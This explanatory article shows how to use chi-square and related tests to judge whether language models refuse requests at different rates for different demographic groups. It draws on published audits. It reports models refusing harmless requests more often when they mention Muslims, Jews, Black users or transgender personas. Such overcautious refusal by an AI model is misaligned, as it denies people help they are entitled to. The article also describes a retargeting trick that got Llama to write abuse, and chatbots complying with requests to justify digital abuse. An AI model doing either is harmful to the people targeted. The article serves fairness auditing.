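# Chi-square tests on refusal rates across demographic groups: sample size, effect size and real disparity

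## What a chi-square test on refusals asks

A refusal audit compares how often a language model refuses requests that involve different demographic groups. Developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to decline some requests, often with a stock reply like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and the auditor wants to know whether the model refuses at the same rate for each group. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts for each group, labels every response as a refusal or an answer, and divides each group's refusals by its total responses to get a refusal rate. Because the number of responses is finite, the rates almost always differ by chance, even when the model's refusals have nothing to do with the group. The chi-square test of independence, which goes back to work by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1900, is a common way to judge whether the rates differ by more than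 chance would produce.

A chi-square test compares counts, and a disparity in refusals is visible only when refusals are counted and compared across groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models about everyday situations, such as renting a room or working with a colleague, that involved either American or North Korean people with a past or present mental-health condition. One model, Meta's Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. Each refusal was polite and unremarkable on its own. Kashif and colleagues ran the refusals through seven automated bias-scoring tools, which did not identify the gap because they scored each response separately, with nothing to compare it against.

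### The group as subject and the group as user

Refusal audits come in two designs. The demographic group is either the subject of the prompt, as in a request for a joke about Canadians, or the user's stated identity, as when a prompt opens with "I'm Canadian" and then asks for something unrelated. How to interpret a high refusal rate depends on the design and on whether the request is harmful.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) varied the group that harmful prompts target. They used 800 templates, each a request for demeaning text with a blank for the target, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups. Models should refuse all of these prompts, so a group with a higher refusal rate is better protected. Averaged over the models, the most protected groups were Mexicans among the nationalities, transgender men and women among the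 genders, and Jews among the religions. Models complied more often when the target was American, French, male or Taoist. Khorramrouz and Levy consider this a defect even though it favours marginalized groups, partly because people can exploit it. When they gave Llama 3.1 a text it had already written against a less protected group and asked it to change the target to a group it had refused to attack, it complied in about nine cases out of ten.

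When a harmless prompt mentions a group, a refusal indicates worse service to that group rather than protection from harm. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, innocuous sentences to complete and varied only the name in them. The model completed a sentence about John signing up his kids to do something with a fun art class, but when the name was Mohammed, it refused on the ground that it could not encourage violence. Chehbouni and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm, which means that a system performs worse for some groups than for others. They contrast it with representational harm, the spread of demeaning stereotypes, which the refusals were supposed to prevent.

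Later audits found the same kind of gap in newer models. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that take both images and text, Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of requests about pictured Asian people and 35.4 percent of those about pictured Black people, while four of the six models refused almost no requests about any group. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that a small version of Llama 3.1 refused 16.32 percent of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. A related Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, a case where the group mentioned in the prompt was also the user's own.

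Prompts about Jewish people therefore have a high refusal rate in both this audit and Khorramrouz and Levy's. In this audit, models refused harmless conversation about them more often, while in Khorramrouz and Levy's, models were less willing to write abuse about them. If an auditor pools harmful and benign prompts in one table, the refusal rate mixes these two behaviors and is hard to interpret. An auditor also can't use one kind of refusal to estimate the other, because Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation across 21 models between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones.

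The second design holds the request constant and changes who seems to be making it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 a one-line biography of the user and asked it to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia. They counted evasive replies as refusals. Refusal was 7.5 percentage points more likely when the biography began "I'm Black" than when it began "I'm White". In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, the same picture and classification task under different personas. The model refused transgender and non-binary personas significantly more often. These tasks are harmless, so users who are refused more often get less use out of the model.

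Some identity audits use requests that a model arguably should refuse. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had simulated users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 and then ask, for instance, how people cheat on tests. Asian-American personas drew more refusals than other ethnic groups. Because the group is asking rather than being targeted, a high refusal rate doesn't protect any particular group. Li and colleagues treat the gap as unequal utility, which seems right for requests that a model could reasonably either answer or refuse. For a plainly dangerous request, a low refusal rate would be the concern, because it would mean the model's safeguards are weaker for users who claim that identity.

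### From counts to a p-value

The arithmetic of the test is identical in all these cases. Take an invented audit of three groups, A, B and C, with 100 prompts each, in which the model refuses 70, 80 and 90 of them. The auditor arranges the results in a contingency table, a table of counts with one row per group and one column per outcome. (An audit can have more columns. Khorramrouz and Levy use a third for partial refusals, where the model complies but adds a disclaimer.)

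| Group | Refused: observed (expected) | Answered: observed (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 (80) | 30 (20) | 100 |
| B | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 100 |
| C | 90 (80) | 10 (20) | 100 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The hypothesis being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that the probability of refusal is the same in every row. If it is, the best estimate of that probability is the overall refusal rate, 240 out of 300 responses, or 80 percent. We would then expect about 80 refusals and 20 answers in each group of 100. The table shows these expected counts in brackets. Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of responses, N. For refusals in group A, that is 100 × 240 ÷ 300 = 80.

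The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts (O) lie from the expected ones (E), summed over every cell:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Squaring stops positive and negative deviations from cancelling. Dividing by E scales each deviation to its expected count, since a deviation of 10 is more surprising when the expected count is 20 than when it is 80. In the refused column, groups A and C each contribute 10² ÷ 80 = 1.25. In the answered column, they each contribute 10² ÷ 20 = 5. Group B matches its expected counts and contributes nothing. The total is 1.25 + 1.25 + 5 + 5 = 12.5.

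Whether 12.5 is large depends on what values chance alone would produce. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of requests whatever the group, and an auditor repeats the 300-prompt audit thousands of times. Chi-square would vary from run to run, averaging about 2, with mostly small values and a few much larger ones. The chi-square distribution closely describes this pattern. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom (df), the number of cells that can still vary once the row and column totals are fixed, which for this table is (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2. With 2 degrees of freedom, 5 percent of the runs would exceed 5.99 and 1 percent would exceed 9.21. The share that would reach 12.5 or more is about 0.002, or one run in 500.

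That share is the p-value, the probability of a test statistic at least this large if the groups did not differ and the test's assumptions held. By convention, an auditor rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Chance can affect the refusal counts in two ways. Kashif and colleagues ran their models at a setting that makes the choice of each word partly random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Al Hasan and Biswas switched this randomness off, so their models return the same response to the same prompt every time, and chance affects only which prompts were in the set. The null hypothesis then concerns the larger set of similar prompts that the auditor might have used instead.

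The same steps can be applied to Kashif and colleagues' counts. Llama 3.1 refused 63 of 120 prompts overall, so the expected number of refusals is 31.5 for each nationality. The observed numbers were 43 and 20. Chi-square is 17.7 with 1 degree of freedom, which gives a p-value below 0.0001. This p-value is only approximate, because the 60 responses for each nationality came from two versions of 30 prompts. Instead of this test, Kashif and colleagues used a resampling method that keeps related responses together.

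Relatedness of this kind violates the p-value's assumption that the responses are independent. The test also assumes that every label is correct, so that the refused column contains all the refusals and nothing else. Finally, the expected counts must be large enough for the smooth curve to approximate the true distribution. A common rule of thumb for a two-by-two table is an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. For a larger table, at least 80% of the cells should have an expected count of 5 or more, and none should have an expected count of zero. The smallest expected count in the invented audit is 20, well above the minimum.

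### What rejection establishes

Rejecting the null hypothesis in the three-group example supports only the conclusion that the refusal proportions for A, B and C are not all equal. That conclusion could still be wrong, and the p-value is not the probability that it is. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against this reading in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the American Statistical Association's position. A p-value of 0.002 describes how unusual the data would be if the model treated the groups alike. It does not mean there is a 0.2 percent chance that the model does so.

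Failing to reject the null hypothesis establishes even less. Khorramrouz and Levy obtained a p-value of 0.087 for gender in OpenAI's GPT-4o and present it as the only exception to the bias they found. The result is compatible with equal treatment of the genders, but also with a modest disparity.

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show which groups differ. The statistic would still be 12.5 if A had 90 refusals and C had 70, because squaring removes the direction of each deviation. Refusal counts of 74, 74 and 92 give a similar value, 13.5, even though A and B then have identical rates and only C differs. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, describes chi-square as an omnibus test because, with more than one degree of freedom, the source of a significant result is unclear without further analysis.

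The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. Suppose the model had refused 30, 20 and 10 prompts instead of 70, 80 and 90. This swaps the table's two columns, so chi-square is still 12.5 and the p-value is the same. But the highest refusal rate is now three times the lowest, instead of 1.3 times.

A small p-value also doesn't show why the groups differ. The figures of 70, 80 and 90 may arise because the model responds to the group, because the prompts for one group were worded more provocatively, or because the software that labels refusals missed more of them for one group than for another.

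Whether the gap matters is a judgement about who it affects and how. Wasserstein and Lazar state that statistical significance is not the same as human or economic significance. If the 300 prompts ask for abuse directed at each group, group A is worse off, because the model wrote 30 abusive texts about it and 10 about group C. If they are ordinary requests from users who say they belong to each group, group C is worse off, because its users got 10 answers while group A's users got 30.

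## Degrees of freedom when there are many groups

In the three-group audit, a chi-square of 12.5 with 2 degrees of freedom gave a p-value of 0.002. An audit of 21 nationalities has 20 or 40 degrees of freedom, depending on whether the auditor sorts responses into two or three categories, and the same chi-square would not be statistically significant in either case.

### Counting the free cells

In the three-group audit, each group had 100 prompts and the model refused 240 prompts in total. Given these totals, if the model refused 70 prompts for group A and 80 for group B, it must have refused 240 − 70 − 80 = 90 for group C. Subtracting each group's refusals from 100 gives the number answered. Two cells determine the other four, so the table has 2 degrees of freedom.

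The same reasoning works for any table. With r rows and c columns, the last cell in each row follows from the row total, and the whole last row follows from the column totals. The counts can vary freely only in the remaining block:

df = (r − 1) × (c − 1)

Pearson got the degrees of freedom wrong in 1900, when he argued that they equal the number of cells minus one even if the expected counts come from the data being tested. The dispute lasted until Ronald Fisher's papers of 1922 and 1924. Pearson's rule would give the three-group table 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.029 instead of 0.002.

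### How the distribution changes with df

When the groups do not differ, chi-square averages about df. A cell's squared deviation, (O − E)², then averages about E × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share), where the shares are the row and column totals divided by N. Chi-square divides the squared deviation by E, so each cell contributes about (1 − row share) × (1 − column share) on average. In the three-group audit, each group has a third of the responses, and 80 percent of all responses are refusals. A refused cell therefore contributes 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.13 on average, and an answered cell 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53. The three refused cells and three answered cells add up to 2. For any table with r rows and c columns, the terms (1 − row share) sum to r − 1 and the terms (1 − column share) sum to c − 1, so the total is (r − 1) × (c − 1), which is df.

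The spread follows from the definition of the chi-square distribution. With large counts, the statistic behaves like the sum of df independent squared draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One squared draw has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of df and a variance of 2df. A two-by-two table has one degree of freedom, so its statistic behaves like a single squared draw. In Kashif and colleagues' audit, the gap between 43 and 20 refusals out of 60 is 4.20 standard errors, and squaring that gives the chi-square of 17.7 calculated earlier.

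A chi-square value therefore has no meaning without its df. When df is even, the p-value has a simple formula:

p = e^(−χ²/2) × [1 + (χ²/2) + (χ²/2)²/2! + …], with df/2 terms in the brackets

For a chi-square of 20, the p-value is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, multiplied by the sum in the bracket. With 2 degrees of freedom that sum is 1, so the p-value is about 0.00005. With 8 degrees of freedom the sum is 1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7, and the p-value rises to 0.010. With 20 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.46, because chance alone would produce an average chi-square of 20.

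| df | Example | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% critical value | p-value if χ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 groups, 2 outcomes | 2 | 2.0 | 5.99 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 5 groups, 2 outcomes | 4 | 2.8 | 9.49 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 5 groups, 3 outcomes | 8 | 4.0 | 15.51 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 21 groups, 2 outcomes | 20 | 6.3 | 31.41 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 21 groups, 3 outcomes | 40 | 8.9 | 55.76 | 0.997 |

The critical value is the value that the chi-square statistic would exceed 5 percent of the time by chance, so a larger statistic is significant at the 0.05 level.

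Readers can also use the degrees of freedom to check a published table. Khorramrouz and Levy list ten religions and three outcomes, which gives 18, but they report 20, the number for eleven groups.

### How the auditor's categories set df

The auditor decides how finely to divide the groups. The 21 nationalities in Khorramrouz and Levy's audit come from seven regions, and a two-outcome table by region would have 6 degrees of freedom instead of 20. Merging groups makes the test more sensitive if they have similar refusal rates, but hides the difference if they don't. A "North America" row would combine Mexicans, the most refused nationality in that audit, with Americans and Canadians, two of the least refused.

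The auditor also decides whether a partial refusal gets its own column. A 2026 audit of requests about abuse shows how much this can matter. In Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, the groups are relationships rather than demographic groups, but the table has the same form. Lyu and colleagues asked six chatbots to write first-person justifications of digital abuse, such as tracking a woman without her consent, and varied her relationship to the abuser. They sent 320 prompts for each of five relationships. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded as follows:

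| Relationship to the abuser | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse or live-in partner | 290 | 27 | 3 |
| Long-term partner | 307 | 9 | 4 |
| Former partner | 313 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous dating | 317 | 3 | 0 |
| Stranger | 319 | 0 | 1 |

With all three columns, chi-square is 60.8 with 8 degrees of freedom. Lyu and colleagues count a warning followed by the requested text as a failure to refuse, because the user still gets usable text. Merging the last two columns on that basis gives a chi-square of 52.2 with 4 degrees of freedom. Both results are far above their critical values. But if an auditor counts the warnings as refusals instead, chi-square is only 4.9, also with 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.29. (These calculations treat all 1,600 responses as independent. That is only roughly true, since each scenario appears in five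 wordings.)

The two merged tables have the same df and come from the same responses, but one shows an overwhelming difference and the other shows none. An auditor who tried both and reported the smaller p-value would mislead readers. Sharpe repeats advice from 1949 to settle categories before collecting the data if possible, and adds that researchers should avoid tables with more than one degree of freedom where they can. For a refusal audit, this means writing down in advance what counts as a refusal and which groups belong together.

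### One different group among many

Adding groups can also hide a real difference. Suppose a model refuses half of requests about each of 20 nationalities and 65 percent of requests about one other, and an auditor sends 100 prompts for each. If every count matched these rates exactly, chi-square would be 8.6. Chance variation adds about 20 on average, so the average total is about 28.6, below the critical value of 31.41. The overall test would be significant in only about a third of such audits.

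An auditor who suspected that nationality in advance could compare it with the other 20 combined. This two-by-two table has 1 degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.84. The result would be significant in about 84 percent of audits. The overall test does worse on the same data because it also covers every other way in which the 21 groups could differ, and its critical value must allow for chance variation in all of them.

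A column for partial refusals can make the difference even harder to detect. If the model adds disclaimers to the same share of its answers for every nationality, the extra column adds 20 degrees of freedom but no information about the difference. The overall test would then be significant in only about a quarter of audits.

The overall test is more useful when many groups differ slightly, because those differences can add up to a large chi-square even if no single group stands out.

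### Finding which groups differ

Many researchers stop at a significant overall result or pick out the most striking percentage by eye. Sharpe looked at 13 psychology articles containing 34 chi-square tests with more than one degree of freedom, and the researchers did no further analysis for almost all of the tests.

Judging by eye which cells produced a significant result can go wrong when groups differ in size. One of Sharpe's examples is a study of 553 patients under three models of care, with five types of insurance. The overall test was significant (chi-square 18.89, df 8, p = 0.015). The researchers attributed this to the 61 percent of patients in one model who had commercial insurance, the highest percentage in the table. But that model had only 33 patients, so a high percentage could easily arise by chance. Once Sharpe took group size into account, five other cells deviated more from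 their expected counts.

Sharpe's measure for this is the adjusted standardized residual, which divides a cell's deviation by its standard error:

adjusted residual = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − row total/N) × (1 − column total/N)]

The two factors in brackets also gave the cell's average contribution to chi-square. If the groups do not differ, an adjusted residual behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. In the three-group audit, the residual for refusals in group A is (70 − 80) / √(80 × 2/3 × 0.2) = −3.06. Group B's residual is 0 and group C's is +3.06. Unlike chi-square, the residual keeps its sign, which shows that the model refused group A less often than the overall rate and group C more often.

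In a table with two outcomes, a group's adjusted residual is equivalent to comparing that group with all the others combined. For Claude's compliance, with or without a warning, the residuals are 6.6 for a spouse or live-in partner, 0.8 for a long-term partner, −1.3 for a former partner, −2.7 for ambiguous dating and −3.4 for a stranger. The significant chi-square of 52.2 therefore comes mainly from the spouse or live-in partner group, where Claude complied 30 times and the expected count was 10.8.

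For pairwise comparisons, the auditor runs a separate two-by-two test on each pair of groups to see whether one differs from the other. In Claude's table, the compliance rate for a long-term partner is close to the overall average, so the residual is small. But Claude complied 13 times for a long-term partner and once for a stranger, and the test on that pair gives a p-value of 0.001.

Many researchers run these follow-up tests only if the overall test is significant. *Analysis of residuals in contingency tables* (García Pérez, Núñez Antón and Alcalá Quintana, 2015) criticizes this practice, partly because making one test depend on the result of another has distorted error rates in other settings. The practice can also cause an auditor to miss a real difference. In the example of 21 nationalities, an auditor who skipped the overall test and examined the 21 residuals, with a suitable correction,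 would identify the unusual nationality in about 45 percent of audits. Requiring a significant overall test first would reduce that to at most about a third.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Follow-up tests need a correction because each one adds another chance of a false positive. With 21 groups, there are 21 × 20 ÷ 2 = 210 pairs. If the model treated every group alike, an auditor testing each pair at the 0.05 level would expect 10 or 11 significant results.

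The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5 percent. For 210 pairs the threshold is 0.00024, which makes real differences harder to detect. With 100 prompts per group and refusal rates near 50 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points between two groups is significant in a single test, but the corrected threshold requires 26 points. Comparing each group with all the others combined takes only 21 tests, and a gap of 16 points is enough.

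The correction can overturn a result. In Sharpe's insurance example, dividing the significance level by the table's 15 cells raises the cutoff for a residual from 1.96 to 2.96, and no cell reaches it. The overall test was significant, but no single cell can be identified as the reason. In simulations of tables with 12 cells, MacDonald and Gardner (2000), in *Type 1 Error Rate Comparisons of Post Hoc Procedures*, found that adjusted residuals adequately controlled false positives when they lowered the significance level appropriately.

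The R package *chisq.posthoc.test* returns residuals with p-values and applies the Bonferroni correction by default, but an auditor still has to check the number of tests. In a table with two outcomes, the two residuals in each row are equal and opposite, so Claude's five relationships involve five tests, not ten. The residual for ambiguous dating has a p-value of 0.007, which is below the threshold for five tests (0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01) but above the threshold for ten (0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005).

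Two less strict corrections start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The Holm correction compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 percent. It ranks the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × rank ÷ m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

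The ten pairs in Claude's table show the difference. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every pair.

| Rank | Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spouse, stranger | <0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Spouse, ambiguous dating | <0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Spouse, former partner | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Long-term partner, stranger | 0.0012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
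| 5 | Spouse, long-term partner | 0.0073 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Long-term partner, ambiguous dating | 0.0113 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Former partner, stranger | 0.033 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Long-term partner, former partner | 0.17 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Former partner, ambiguous dating | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Ambiguous dating, stranger | 0.32 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Four differences are significant with the Bonferroni correction, five with Holm and seven with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an exploratory audit, where the auditor will retest the flagged groups with new prompts. Holm is better if the auditor will publicly name a group as worse treated, because even one false positive would then be harmful.

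The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not be true of comparisons that share groups. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works however the tests are related. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used it in *StereoTales* to find which pairs of traits language models associate in the characters of their stories. For Claude's ten pairs, Benjamini–Yekutieli gives five differences, the same as Holm.

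Lyu and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons because, they say, their comparisons describe patterns rather than formally test hypotheses. This is reasonable if readers treat each p-value as a rough guide. But if someone picks one of the ten pairs because its p-value is small, that uncorrected p-value doesn't support a claim about the pair.

### Tables with too few refusals

Dividing responses into more groups and outcomes also leaves fewer in each cell. A rule of thumb for the chi-square approximation is that at least 80 percent of the expected counts should be 5 or more. The version Sharpe cites, from the statistician William Cochran, also requires every expected count to be at least 1. Claude's three-column table breaks the 80 percent rule. Claude complied without a warning only 11 times, so the expected count for that outcome is 2.2 for each relationship, which puts five of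 the 15 cells below 5. Merging the two kinds of compliance raises the smallest expected count to 10.8.

A large number of prompts doesn't prevent this problem if one outcome is rare. DeepSeek Chat, another model in the same audit, refused 3 of 1,600 prompts, so the expected number of refusals is 0.6 for each relationship. An auditor can't fix that by merging columns, because there are only two outcomes.

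Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It considers every table with the same row and column totals as the observed one and calculates the probability of each if the groups do not differ. The p-value is the combined probability of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed table. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ prompts and K refusals in total, the probability that k of the refusals fall in the first group is

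P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, K − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The same formula works for compliance. Claude complied 7 times for a former partner and once for a stranger, so the expected count is 4 for each. The chi-square test gave this pair a p-value of 0.033, but Fisher's exact test gives 0.069. With the exact value, Benjamini–Hochberg finds six differences instead of seven.

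Fisher's test tends to be conservative in refusal audits. It treats both the number of prompts per group and the total number of refusals as fixed, but an auditor fixes only the number of prompts, and the total number of refusals varies from run to run. As a result, the test misses some real differences that a less conservative test would find.

When there are many groups, there are usually too many possible tables to list. A computer can instead shuffle the outcomes among the responses thousands of times, keeping all the totals the same, and count how often the shuffled table is at least as extreme as the observed one. Le Jeune and colleagues used a simulated version of Fisher's test for this reason. Their samples were often too small for the chi-square approximation, and the simulated test was more robust in their tests on artificial data.

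An exact test gives a more accurate p-value, but it can't make up for having too few refusals. If all three of DeepSeek's refusals had involved the same relationship, the chi-square test would give a p-value of 0.017 and the exact test 0.040. Any other split of the three refusals would be nonsignificant on the exact test, no matter how differently the model would treat the five relationships over more prompts.

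## Why more prompts make p-values smaller

The three-group audit found refusal rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent with 100 prompts per group, which gives a chi-square of 12.5 and a p-value of 0.002. If the auditor had found the same rates with 40 prompts per group, chi-square would have been 5.0 and the p-value 0.08. With the same rates and 400 prompts per group, chi-square would have been 50 and the p-value about one in 70 billion.

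### Scaling the counts

Suppose every count in a table is m times as large. The row totals, the column totals and N are then also m times as large, and so is each expected count. Each cell now contributes

(mO − mE)² / (mE) = m × (O − E)² / E

so chi-square is m times as large, while the refusal rates and the degrees of freedom stay the same. For a two-by-two table with cells a, b, c and d, row totals r₁ and r₂, and column totals c₁ and c₂, Hanley, in *Analysis of Proportions*, gives a shortcut that shows this directly:

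χ² = N × (ad − bc)² / (r₁ × r₂ × c₁ × c₂)

When the proportions stay the same, the squared term and the product in the denominator both grow with the fourth power of the counts. Their growth cancels, so chi-square increases in proportion to N. In Hanley's example, two studies have the same proportions but sample sizes of 87 and 8,700, and the larger study's chi-square is 100 times the smaller one's.

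A difference that hardly anyone would notice can therefore produce any p-value. Suppose a model refuses 50 percent of requests about one group and 51 percent about another:

| Prompts per group | Refusals | χ² (df = 1) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 and 1,020 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 and 10,200 | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 and 51,000 | 20.0 | <0.00001 |

### What chi-square averages when the groups differ

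The table holds the observed rates fixed. In a real audit they change as more responses come in, because chance gaps shrink and real ones remain. Chance typically moves a count away from its expected value, E, by an amount proportional to √N. The chi-square statistic squares that deviation and divides it by E, which is proportional to N, so the contribution from chance stays about the same size as N grows. A real difference moves the count by an amount proportional to N, so its contribution grows with N.

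The effect size w measures the real part. Let p₁ be the true share of all responses that belong in a cell, and p₀ the share that would belong there if every group had the overall refusal rate. Then

w = √[Σ (p₁ − p₀)² / p₀]

where the sum covers every cell. With equal groups and refusal rates of 50 and 51 percent, the overall rate is 50.5 percent. Refusals for the first group make up 0.25 of all responses, compared with 0.2525 if the rates were equal. The other three cells are also off by 0.0025, and w comes to 0.01. For the three-group audit, if its observed rates were the true ones, w would be 0.20.

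The average chi-square is then approximately

df + N × w²

If the groups don't differ, w is 0 and the average stays at df however many prompts the auditor sends. For any w above 0, the second term grows without limit as prompts are added, so the result is eventually significant. In the 50 and 51 percent example, the average is about 1.4 with 2,000 prompts per group and 21 with 100,000. These averages are 1 higher than the values in the table because they include chance variation.

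Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, simulated tests that compare two language systems, running 20 tests at each sample size from 30 to 25,000. When the systems differed, the p-values approached zero as the sample grew, but when there was no difference, they ranged between 0 and 1 at every size.

P-values typically shrink toward zero exponentially as the sample grows, as Shalizi (2015) shows in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*. For refusal rates of 50 and 51 percent, each additional 23,000 prompts per group divides the typical p-value by roughly ten once the audit is large.

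### Power and the smallest detectable gap

Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. To calculate it, we need the distribution of the chi-square statistic when the groups differ. A real difference moves the centres of the bell curves described earlier away from 0, so the sum of squared draws follows a noncentral chi-square distribution. Its noncentrality parameter is the sum of the squared centres, which equals N × w².

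With 2,000 prompts per group and refusal rates of 50 and 51 percent, N × w² is 0.4. A two-by-two table has one draw, centred at √0.4 = 0.63. The result is significant if the draw falls outside ±1.96, which happens in about 10 percent of audits. This percentage is the test's power, and it rises to 52 percent with 20,000 prompts per group and 99 percent with 100,000. Researchers often aim for 80 percent, which here takes about 39,000 prompts per group.

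Small audits, by contrast, can miss real differences. If the true refusal rates are 50 and 70 percent and the auditor sends 20 prompts per group, the test will miss the difference about three times out of four. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 94 prompts per group.

An auditor can also fix the number of prompts and calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the test would detect with a chosen power. For two groups with n prompts each and an average refusal rate p, the gap that gives 80 percent power is approximately

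(1.96 + 0.84) × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

Near a refusal rate of 50 percent, the detectable gap is 20 percentage points with 100 prompts per group, 10 points with 400 and 2 points with 10,000. Halving the gap takes four times as many prompts. The 20-point figure is higher than the 14-point threshold for significance given earlier for 100 prompts per group, because a true gap of 14 points would produce an observed gap below 14 about half the time. Kashif and colleagues had only 60 responses per nationality, enough to detect a gap of about 26 points if the responses were independent. Their p-value was still tiny because the observed gap was 38 points.

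The detectable gap also depends on the overall refusal rate. Rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by one point, just as 50 and 51 percent do, but w is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. About 2,300 prompts per group are enough to detect the first gap with 80 percent power. However, for a given number of prompts, rare refusals make the ratio between two groups' refusal rates harder to estimate. Hanley notes that the effective sample size for such a ratio is the number of cases with the less common outcome. An audit with 1,600 responses and 3 refusals therefore provides very little information about whether one group's refusal rate is twice another's.

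The N × w² needed for 80 percent power also rises with the degrees of freedom, from 7.8 for a two-by-two table to about 21 for a table of 21 groups and two outcomes. In the earlier example of one unusual nationality among 21, N × w² was 8.6 with 100 prompts per nationality, so the auditor would have needed about 245 prompts per nationality to reach 80 percent power.

### Berkson's objection

The statistician Joseph Berkson used the growth of chi-square with sample size to argue against the test. In *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938), he concluded that "it is no test at all" if we know the result in advance. He wrote that this happens with an extremely large number of observations, such as 200,000, because the p-value will be below any usual threshold.

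Ronald Fisher had described the same property as an advantage three years earlier, because a larger experiment can detect smaller departures from the null hypothesis. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, recounts how Fisher and Berkson later argued about it. In 1942 Berkson used an example from Fisher's book in which the plotted data looked like a straight line, but a test found a significant departure from one. Fisher replied that Berkson was trusting a subjective impression over an objective test. The exchange did not settle whether a departure too small to see on a plot was worth detecting.

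The blog post *The simplest demo that big data breaks p-value stats* (2021) shows that a tiny departure from independence can produce a very small p-value when the sample is large. It starts with a three-by-three table of 162 observations that is one observation away from exact independence and has a chi-square of about 0.05. Multiplying every count by 1,000 raises chi-square to 46 and reduces the p-value to 0.0000000024, although the rows still have almost identical proportions.

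The problem became more common as researchers gained access to data from the internet. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed large-sample studies of information systems, often with well over 10,000 observations. Many supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. Zhu and colleagues apply the argument to language systems. Two systems almost never have exactly equal scores, so a large enough test set will make the difference significant. Gelman (2009), in *the sample size*, calls the chi-square test a crude measure of sample size for the same reason.

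### Can two refusal rates be exactly equal?

Berkson's objection assumes that the null hypothesis is never exactly true. With human subjects, this is a general claim about the world, but researchers can test it more directly in language models by changing one word of a prompt and examining what happens inside the model.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely put a standard language model in different internal states at the last token (the prompt's final word or word fragment). They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions are possible if two words have identical internal representations, or if the software rounds the model's numbers coarsely. Otherwise, because the model computes its next-word probabilities from this state,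 replacing "Canadian" with "Mexican" should almost always change the probability of a refusal at least slightly.

This doesn't mean the refusal rates must differ. When an auditor switches off the randomness, the model always outputs its most probable next word, so a small shift in the probabilities often leaves the response unchanged. A model could refuse the same prompts for both groups, or none. Shifts on different prompts can also go in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

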